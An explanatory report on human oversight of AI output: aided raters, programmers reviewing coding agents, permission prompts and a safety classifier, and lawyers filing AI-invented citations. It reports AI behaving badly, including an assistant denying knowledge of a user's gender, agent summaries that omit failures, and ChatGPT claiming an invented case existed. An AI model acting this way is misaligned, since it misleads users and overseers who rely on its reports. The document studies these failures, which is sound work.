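| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
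| Raters wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who could always tell whether to use the rater's answer or Sonnet's would fail only when both were wrong, and so would reach 78.0% accuracy. That is almost 13 points higher than Sonnet's accuracy, even though the raters were slightly less accurate than Sonnet overall.

The potential gain depends on how much the errors overlap. If the raters' errors were independent of Sonnet's, both would be wrong on about 13% of items (0.375 × 0.347), and someone who always picked the correct answer when either gave it would score 87%. Both were actually wrong on 22%, so their errors are correlated, perhaps because some items are hard for everyone. On the items that Shi and colleagues held back for testing, errors were more strongly correlated between two AI models, Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash (0.60), than between raters and models (0.41). Choosing perfectly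 between the two models would give a score of 74.9%, compared with 78% to 79% for choosing between either model and the raters.

### What the help did

With the first kind of help, Sonnet provided up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale, and the rater chose one or gave a different answer. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid Sonnet's confidence so that raters would not simply choose the answer with the highest confidence.

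With the second kind, Gemini split the task into subtasks. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which the rater could edit, and left the rest to the rater. It then either split the unresolved parts again or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

| Kind of help | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
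| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Shared subtasks (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

With Sonnet's help, raters improved on items where the model already had the right answer, but they lost roughly two in five of the corrections they would otherwise have made. A developer looking only at overall accuracy would miss this loss, because accuracy barely changed with candidate answers and rose slightly with subtasks. With candidate answers, the share of items on which only the raters were right falls from 12.7% to about 7%, so a perfect chooser between the raters' answers and Sonnet's would be right on about 72% of items instead of 78%. The correlation between the raters' errors and Sonnet's, calculated from the same figures, rises from about 0.4 to about 0.6, which makes a rater with Sonnet's help about as independent of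 Sonnet as Gemini was.

Help from AI also made raters less accurate on unsafe plans for the household robot. Unaided committees judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly, compared with 81.2% for committees with candidate answers and 84.9% for committees with subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans improved, so the help seems to have made raters more willing to approve plans.

On the deception items where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate answer was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a listed candidate picked the right one. In one of these conversations, an assistant told a user that they were statistically less likely to develop an eating disorder, which assumed the user was male. It then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive. Sonnet's preferred answer was that the claim was truthful, and its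 alternative pointed out the earlier assumption. Two of the three raters who saw both answers chose the one Sonnet preferred.

Subtasks should have kept raters working on the parts that were hard for Gemini, but Gemini rarely had low confidence. On questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left the rater nothing to answer. Some subtasks also covered the whole judgment instead of one part of it. When raters chose between two replies to a worried screenwriter, Gemini's subtasks included "Which option is better overall?", with its choice already entered. All three raters who had Gemini's help agreed with that choice, whereas the three unaided raters had chosen the other reply.

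### How far the comparison can be trusted

Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies over the summer of 2026 and can't establish that participants were assigned to them at random, so they describe the differences as observational. This matters most for the robot plans, because only 11 people made all the unaided judgements, compared with 21 and 43 people in the two conditions with help. A few unusually cautious people among the 11 could account for part of the drop.

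Unaided raters also answered the questions themselves and never saw an AI answer to accept or reject. The 36.7% therefore measures how often they were right when Sonnet was wrong, not how often they would catch its errors. *EduPanel* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. Experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If they had changed every rating they disagreed with, their review would have improved accuracy only if the AI judge was wrong more than about 19% of the time. In practice, they revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so most of the errors they noticed had no effect.

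Another limit is that Shi and colleagues chose items that are hard for models. They looked for datasets where a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected several that models already answered almost perfectly. If the effects in the table stayed the same on easier items, candidate answers would raise raters' overall accuracy once the model was right more than about 69% of the time. That would help someone who needs the raters' answers and has no other use for the model. A developer who already has the model's answers gains only when raters correct them, and raters did that less often when they saw the candidate answers.

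The comparison also uses answers that Sonnet and Gemini gave separately, which sometimes differed from what raters saw. On two of the eight datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping raters. Candidate answers lowered raters' accuracy by 26 points on one of these, a set of factual questions, and poor advice may explain much of that drop.

### Choosing between the rater and the model

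A developer could leave raters unaided and choose between their answer and the model's afterwards. Only the raters were right on 12.7% of items and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%, so always using the raters' answers would lower accuracy by 2.8 points compared with always using Sonnet's. A rule for choosing between them improves on Sonnet alone only if it selects the raters' answer on more items from the first group than from the second.

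Shi and colleagues tested several rules that use confidence to choose between the raters' answer and the model's. One rule took whichever answer came with more confidence, and another used the raters' answer when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. The tests covered 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of answers. Even when the researchers picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better of the two sources alone.

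The rules failed because confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. When a right and a wrong answer from Sonnet are picked at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Another measure of confidence, how often the model repeats an answer over five attempts, fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. On unsafe robot tasks, wrong answers that Sonnet gave all five times blocked 39 corrections that raters could have made.

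Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had found something similar with an older model, GPT-5-mini. Choosing by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. They also found that seeing the model's two likeliest answers raised raters' accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. They tested this on fewer than 200 items, all drawn from those on which the model was least confident, so the result doesn't refute the larger fall that Shi and colleagues found. It does suggest that showing raters candidate answers doesn't always make them correct fewer of the model's mistakes.

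### When the two together beat the better one

Experiments on many other tasks have found broadly similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 studies, mostly of older systems that classify or predict. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Combining them tended to produce gains where people were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better.

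Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier ones. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies didn't test the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. It also slightly understates how well the combination did, because the higher of two measured scores is likely to be partly luck. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this comes from comparing different experiments, so dividing the task may not be the cause.

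These are averages, and some combinations of people and AI do better than either alone. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had crowd workers check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI rater that searched the web was right on 87.7% of them, and the workers' majority vote was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and the workers were right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' votes for those sentences and the AI's ratings for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%, because the AI's low confidence identified a group of sentences on which people were clearly better.

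They then compared nine kinds of help on the same 280 sentences. Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict helped a great deal when the verdict was right but did the most harm when it was wrong. The most effective kind of help showed only search results and quotations from web pages. With this evidence, individual raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. Majority votes from raters with this evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

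The contrast with candidate answers is probably because a quotation leaves the rater to reach a conclusion, while a candidate answer with a rationale supplies one. A quotation can therefore be useful even if the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. CriticGPT also improved error detection, since contractors who started from its critiques wrote more thorough code reviews than contractors without help. Each of its comments quoted a piece of code and described an alleged fault, so contractors could check the claim, and they often deleted it. Contractors with this help were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, but they reported fewer imaginary bugs.

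In a later round of Jain and colleagues' study, with more practised raters, evidence no longer made a significant difference. Unaided individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters worse. Combining the AI's ratings with those of practised, unaided raters gave 90.3%, so practice may account for part of the improvement to 91.3%. No one has shown that evidence would help with the deception items, where a rater has to interpret a conversation and a web search may turn up nothing relevant. Shi and colleagues recommend testing evidence, along with cognitive forcing, on wrong answers that a model gives with high confidence.

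## Programmers supervising coding agents

A programmer who hands a job to a coding agent may see very little of the work, whereas raters can read the whole answer they are judging. Given a request such as "let members cancel a booking", the agent plans the job, edits files, runs commands and tests, and tries again when something fails. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the longest uninterrupted runs of its coding agent, Claude Code, had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

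A programmer supervising a coding agent sees a plan, perhaps some requests for permission, a closing summary and a list of passed tests. All of these can look fine when the code is wrong. The agent may depart from its plan, the summary may leave out a failure, and the tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that experienced developers still tend to treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

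A longer run also gives an agent more chances to make errors. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never repairs a mistake, would finish 50 steps without an error only about 61% of the time. Real agents repair some mistakes, but presumably mostly those that crash the program or fail a test, so the mistakes left at the end are more likely to be ones that do neither.

### An error that passes its tests

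In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted silent errors in short Python programs. In one task, the agent had to write a function that merges overlapping classes in a room's timetable but keeps them separate if one starts exactly when the other ends. The faulty code merged these back-to-back classes too, because it compared the second class's start time with the first's end time using `<=` instead of `<`.

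The table shows what each version does with a class from 9:00 to 10:00 and a second class in the same room. The times are illustrative.

| Second class | Correct code | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 to 10:30 | Merges them | Merges them |
| 11:00 to 12:00 | Keeps them separate | Keeps them separate |
| 10:00 to 11:00 | Keeps them separate | Merges them |

Tests that include only the first two cases pass on both versions. The faulty program doesn't crash, and its output looks like an ordinary timetable with one long class. To find the error, the programmer has to notice that back-to-back classes are a separate case and test them, or spot the extra character in the code. Only one of the 12 people who received this error fixed it.

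In a billing task, the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 people fixed it. Most people know what a refund should do to a bill, so they probably had a better idea of what to test.

### Feeling careful, acting careful and catching the error

In the experiment, 36 participants each did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent error for another, and code that failed the tests for the third, with a comment pointing out the problem. Participants had to pass the tests before handing in their work, but they were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

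Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the error.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how careful people think they have been), behavioural oversight (what they do to check the work) and effective oversight (whether they find and fix the error). Nearly all participants acted carefully in some way, as the table shows, but many of their checks could not have revealed the error.

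| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Programmers fixed the error in two more tasks in other ways. In 23 tasks, the only extra checks were general ones, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In five others, programmers produced evidence of the error but didn't recognise what it meant. An employer who counted tests run or questions asked would have recorded oversight in 65 tasks, but oversight worked in only 28.

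Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the error and testing again, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have been enough to fix the missed errors. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide to whether they had fixed the error than their confidence was, but only relative to their usual ratings. The 16 participants who fixed one silent error and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough (out of 5) on the task where they fixed it. However, finding the error may have convinced them that they had been thorough.

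Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many errors programmers fixed, possibly because programmers who use agents, like chatbot users, rarely find out about the errors they miss.

Between the rounds, participants received feedback on how their first three programs had done. They fixed 28% of silent errors in the first round and 51% in the second. They didn't check more often, but they recognised errors more often when they checked. Their confidence hardly changed. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

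A visible failure might also make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This looks like the complacency that steady automation produced in flight simulators, but the 1 of 11 comes from only six people. Even if those 11 tasks were independent, one success would be compatible with a true fix rate of up to about 40%.

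Fading alertness also doesn't quite explain the pattern. Participants who met the silent error before that round's visible failure fixed about 39% of these errors, so fading alertness should have returned people to roughly that level, not to 9%. The difference between the two groups remained after adjustment for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as only suggestive.

The programs were short and the stakes were low. One participant said the tasks didn't seem serious enough to deserve more effort. Programmers at work have more reason to care about the result, but they also have far more code to read.

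### Twice as much code for each reviewer

Most software teams have a second safeguard. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague can read it and ask for corrections before anyone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this safeguard at a software company with 802 developers, using records from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

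At the company He and colleagues studied, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month by April 2026, up from 21 in early 2025. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. Their main estimate is that adopting and using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, and they regard the company, which put no limit on spending on AI tools, as an unusually favourable case.

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

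| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares apply to the tripled volume, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests at the end as at the start, while the number nobody reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but silently approved about twice as many as before.

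The usual signs of trouble did not appear. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly. These figures might seem to suggest that the lost human review had been adding little.

The merge rate depends on how strict reviewers are, so it can stay level while quality falls if reviewers become more lenient. Developers revert a change only if they notice a problem. Suppose 4% of merged changes are bad and developers notice and revert half of them, for a revert rate of 2%. If 8% are bad and developers notice and revert only a quarter, the revert rate is still 2%, but the share of bad changes left in the product has tripled from 2% to 6%. Reverts also miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. He et al. conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality. Their data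 support this but do not rule out a gradual decline.

After the target was set, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests that month, after adjustment for size. They drew slightly more comments and were about as likely to get a human review. The fall in review therefore seems to have affected all code, rather than AI-written code in particular, as the volume grew beyond what reviewers could read.

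There are similar signs in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that in leading open-source AI projects, human review comments per line of code fell as output grew. This is weaker evidence of worse review, because AI tools may use more lines for the same job.

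### Approving fewer steps

Programmers can also supervise an agent while it works. By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Users can instead let the agent proceed without asking. Experienced users do so more often, according to Anthropic figures in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

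| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Steps at which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, approving fewer actions could help users focus their oversight where it is needed, since someone who has to approve 60 commands, most of them as harmless as listing the files in a folder, may have little attention left for a risky one.

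The same figures could also come from complacent users who interrupt only when something obvious, such as a crash, forces them to. An interruption shows that somebody was watching at that moment, but not how many errors they missed at other times. People who reach hundreds of sessions are also those who liked the agent enough to keep using it, so the table may not show how any one person changes. The two explanations differ in how many errors they predict will get through. In the Python experiment, people with more experience of agents caught no more silent errors, which is discouraging.

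In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code subscribers. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The high approval rate for prompts doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe.

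Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, whereas the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped just under 90%.

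Anthropic makes the product, and the testers weren't risking their own code, so programmers may catch far more than 13.6% of dangerous commands on their own systems. The comparison also covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks safe ones. Still, the testers missed so many dangerous commands that approving each step looks like poor protection, at least in long sessions.

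### More use and less trust

In surveys, developers report trusting AI less than they used to, even as automatic approval has spread. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) presents a survey of more than 49,000 developers. The share who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% to 84% in a year, while the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33% (Rowe, *Survey*, 2025). The share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46% (The Letter Two, *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises*, 2025).

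Only 14% of these developers used agents daily at the time, and 87% worried about the accuracy of the agents' output, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. In the 2026 survey, which He and colleagues cite, over 70% of developers said they used some kind of AI every day. Comparisons between years are rough because Stack Overflow reworded its question about AI use in 2026. Our World in Data also notes that the respondents are not a random sample of developers.

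As with chatbots, people can trust the output less and still rely on it. A developer with ten more pull requests waiting may approve one without reading it properly.

### Whether supervising agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of agents makes such lapses likely. Users have to do their own work while supervising the agent. Agents produce reasoning, commands and edits faster than anyone can follow, then ask for quick approval, so users take shortcuts. Over time, users also write and debug less code themselves, so they lose skills they need to judge the agent's work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

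They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users can distort the training, as raters can, by rewarding confident summaries and simplified plans that make errors even harder to notice.

The evidence for this argument is uneven. The fall in refusals during Anthropic's test sessions fits the claim about fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. These experiments show that AI can keep people from learning a skill, but not that experts lose skills they already have. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk but have not measured it in a working product.

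Mitchell and colleagues propose that the agent ask for approval less often, only for consequential actions, and group related changes so that a person can review them together. Before a risky step, it could ask what assumption the approval rests on, or have users record their own view first, although having people decide first brought no overall benefit in the heart-sound experiment. Employers could schedule breaks, have staff regularly work without AI, and stop rewarding volume of output. They could also plant known errors, as with sentinel items, and watch for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. The researchers recommend using several remedies together but have not tested any such combination.

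One reply is that better tools will make most of this supervision unnecessary. If a classifier stops dangerous commands more reliably than people do, and automated tests catch faulty code, programmers can stop approving steps and read only the most important changes. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree and recommend automated checks themselves, but they argue that tools can't cure fatigue or help a reviewer who doesn't understand the system.

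How well this reply works depends on the kind of error. A command that deletes a customer database is dangerous in almost any project, so developers can train a classifier to recognise it. The timetable error involves no dangerous command, and whether back-to-back classes should merge depends on what the timetable is for. A test catches the mistake only if somebody has thought of that case. If the agent misunderstands the requirement and writes both the code and the tests, the code will pass the tests. A second AI model might catch the error, but models often make the same mistakes, as the comparison of Sonnet and Gemini found. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate AI code reviewers.

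Programmers therefore probably lose little by no longer approving each command, provided they spend some of the time they save working out what the program must do and testing cases that the existing tests leave out. Oversight in the Python experiment failed most often at these tasks. Programmers who review selectively also need a rule for choosing what to read. They can easily single out changes that affect payments or live systems, and Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. But such a rule would miss a silent error in a change that looks routine.

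Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he "barely" looks at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check whether anyone at AI companies understands the code at all. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, development of that piece would stop until they could. The auditors would sample only some of the work, so they would miss most individual errors. The main benefit might be that people check AI's work more because they know they could be asked to explain it. An experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more.

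## Lawyers and courts facing invented citations

A lawyer checking a citation knows what to look for, unlike the programmers who missed the timetable error, who had to work out for themselves what to test. Judgments have names and reference numbers, and typing one into a legal database usually shows within a minute or two whether the case exists. The lawyer who signs a court filing also has a clear duty to make sure it is accurate. Even so, judges keep receiving filings that cite cases a language model made up.

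A lawyer who looks up a real case will nearly always find it, so this check has a false override rate close to zero and a catch rate close to one. By the earlier arithmetic, it improves a filing no matter how rare the errors are. Invented citations get through because people skip the check or ignore the result.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had filed it too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes what Mata's lawyers did next.

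Steven Schwartz, who did the legal work, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He normally practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from his family and the press, and assumed it was a kind of "super search engine". He asked it first to argue his side, then to provide supporting case law, then to show him more cases. It produced excerpts from decisions, with judges' names and reference numbers, but at least six of the decisions were invented. Schwartz searched for the full text of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it, but he didn't tell the court.

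Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing in March 2023, declaring under penalty of perjury that it was true. LoDuca had checked its grammar and flow but had read none of the cases it cited. He had known Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted his work.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz later told the court he had thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to get. In April the court ordered copies, and the two lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. A lawyer who read the supposed Varghese decision for its substance should have noticed that a claim about one man's death turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and that the text broke off without a conclusion.

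Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. This was a poor check because the same system had produced the case. It is also unclear when he asked. His first account suggested that the answer had misled him before he submitted the material. In his second, he said he had asked only in May, after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the case was fake. Castel treated these shifting explanations as evidence of bad faith.

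Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. They also had to write to their client and to each judge falsely named as the author of an invented opinion, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem early.

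Castel attached the invented Varghese opinion, marked as not to be cited, to his order. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis both initially loaded the opinion's full text, with links to the other invented cases it mentioned. They removed the text within days, but until then a search of a trusted database could have returned the fake opinion.

### Ayinde v. Haringey

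Frederick Ayinde challenged a London council's failure to house him while it reviewed its decision on his case. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, represented him. Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, wrote the legal grounds, which cited five cases that didn't exist. One of these, *El Gendi*, carried the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates, so anyone who checked only that the number existed would have missed the error.

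Forey denied using AI tools for her research. She later said she might have used AI-generated summaries in web search results without realising what they were (Sharp, 2025, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*). The judge who first dealt with the matter could not determine whether Forey had used AI.

The law centre relied on Forey and did not check the cases that barristers cited. Its staff told the court it hadn't occurred to them that a barrister would rely on cases that didn't exist. When the council's solicitor said he couldn't find the five cases, the centre asked Forey for copies, which she never supplied. Forey drafted a reply that called the mistakes "cosmetic errors". The supervising solicitor approved it on condition that "I" was changed to "we". A paralegal sent the reply, and the court later found that the paralegal was not at fault. In separate proceedings, a barrister who stood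 in for Forey found more non-existent cases in documents Forey had written.

The first judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each in wasted costs, which are costs that a lawyer's improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct causes another party. He also required referrals to the professional regulators. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that a higher panel considered the case alongside another one in June 2025 and decided against contempt proceedings. Sharp held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' free database of judgments, even when someone else did the research. She told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure their lawyers do this, and warned that courts would ask about those measures in future cases.

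### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which a lawyer's brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of review, all by AI, without checking the citations himself.

If each of the three rounds had removed half of the invented cases, the brief would have started with 112, nearly twice the total number of cases in the finished version. Each round must therefore have caught far fewer than half, unless the rounds also added new ones. He may have asked for help only with style, but even a reviewer told to look for invented cases needs access to a database of real ones.

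The court ordered him to explain himself, and his response contained another false citation. While the court was deciding whether to sanction him, he filed another brief with a false citation. In February 2026 Judge Failla entered a default judgment, which meant his client lost without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer personally to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. She held that he would have broken the rules even if his explanation were true, because he had submitted cases without reading them.

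### What the database can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began his database of court cases involving AI hallucinations in April 2025. It held 116 cases from 12 countries the following month (Willison, 2025) and 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). On 10 October 2026, the United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases then listed, or 68%, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The rest came from dozens of other countries. The American share is probably inflated. Charlotin says his coverage is strongest there because court information is easier to obtain.

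Some entries record no sanction, and most do not involve lawyers. Charlotin includes decisions that discuss AI use more than in passing and in which the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. Vaquill counts 885 American entries involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers, of which 116 record a professional sanction. A separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), had reached 100 confirmed or suspected incidents by October 2026, 64% of them involving people without a lawyer. Lee warns that such shares don't show which group makes more errors.

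The error rate is unknown because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Detected cases can also rise much faster than misuse, as these illustrative figures show.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Share with an invented case | 2% | 1% |
| Filings with an invented case | 200 | 400 |
| Share that a court detects and reports | 10% | 40% |
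| Cases in the database | 20 | 160 |

In the table, the database grows eightfold while the number of bad filings doubles and the error rate halves. The other two changes are plausible, because opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented cases and more lawyers use AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

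A falling count is just as hard to interpret. Charlotin's database lists 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second and 376 from the third, and he largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. But he also adds old decisions as he finds them. The database grew by 729 entries between 17 May and 10 October, although the quarterly figures imply only about 600 new decisions in that time. The latest quarters are probably incomplete, and part of the decline may disappear as he adds more cases.

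### Real cases that don't support the claim

Looking up a case shows that it exists, but not that it supports the point it is cited for. The invented Varghese opinion also cited a real decision, *In re Rimstat*, with a correct reference, to support a point about bankruptcy, but that decision is about penalties for lawyers' misconduct and doesn't discuss the point. Forey's grounds similarly stated that a real section of the Housing Act "requires" councils to provide temporary housing during a review, when the section says they "may".

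A lawyer can find this kind of error only by reading the source and comparing it with the claim. If looking up a case takes two minutes and reading the relevant part takes 20, a brief with 60 citations needs two hours of lookups and 20 hours of reading. Reading also involves judgement, because lawyers often disagree about what a decision stands for. A reviewer can therefore reject a sound citation, so the false override rate is no longer close to zero.

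Of 3,609 recorded errors, 53% were invented citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). These figures probably understate how common misrepresentation is. If courts noticed 80% of invented cases but only 20% of misrepresented ones, misrepresentation would actually be about twice as common as invention.

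Suppliers of legal research tools try to prevent both errors by having the model retrieve real cases and write its answer from them. In a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that such tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. They counted answers that were wrong or whose sources didn't support them, so these are not rates of invented cases. They tested the products in 2024, so the figures can't be taken as today's rates. But in *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that tools from trusted suppliers still carry a risk of error.

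More recent evidence concerns general models and academic references. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis that reran old prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models almost never cited sources that didn't exist. The analysis has not been peer reviewed, and a medical AI researcher pointed out that invented references in scientific papers have still increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including old ones.

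Small error rates add up over a long brief. If a tool invented one citation in 100 at random, an unchecked brief with 60 citations would have a 45% chance of containing at least one invented case. As invented citations become rarer, lawyers may also become complacent, stop reading the cases that do exist, and miss errors in how the tool describes them.

### What courts require

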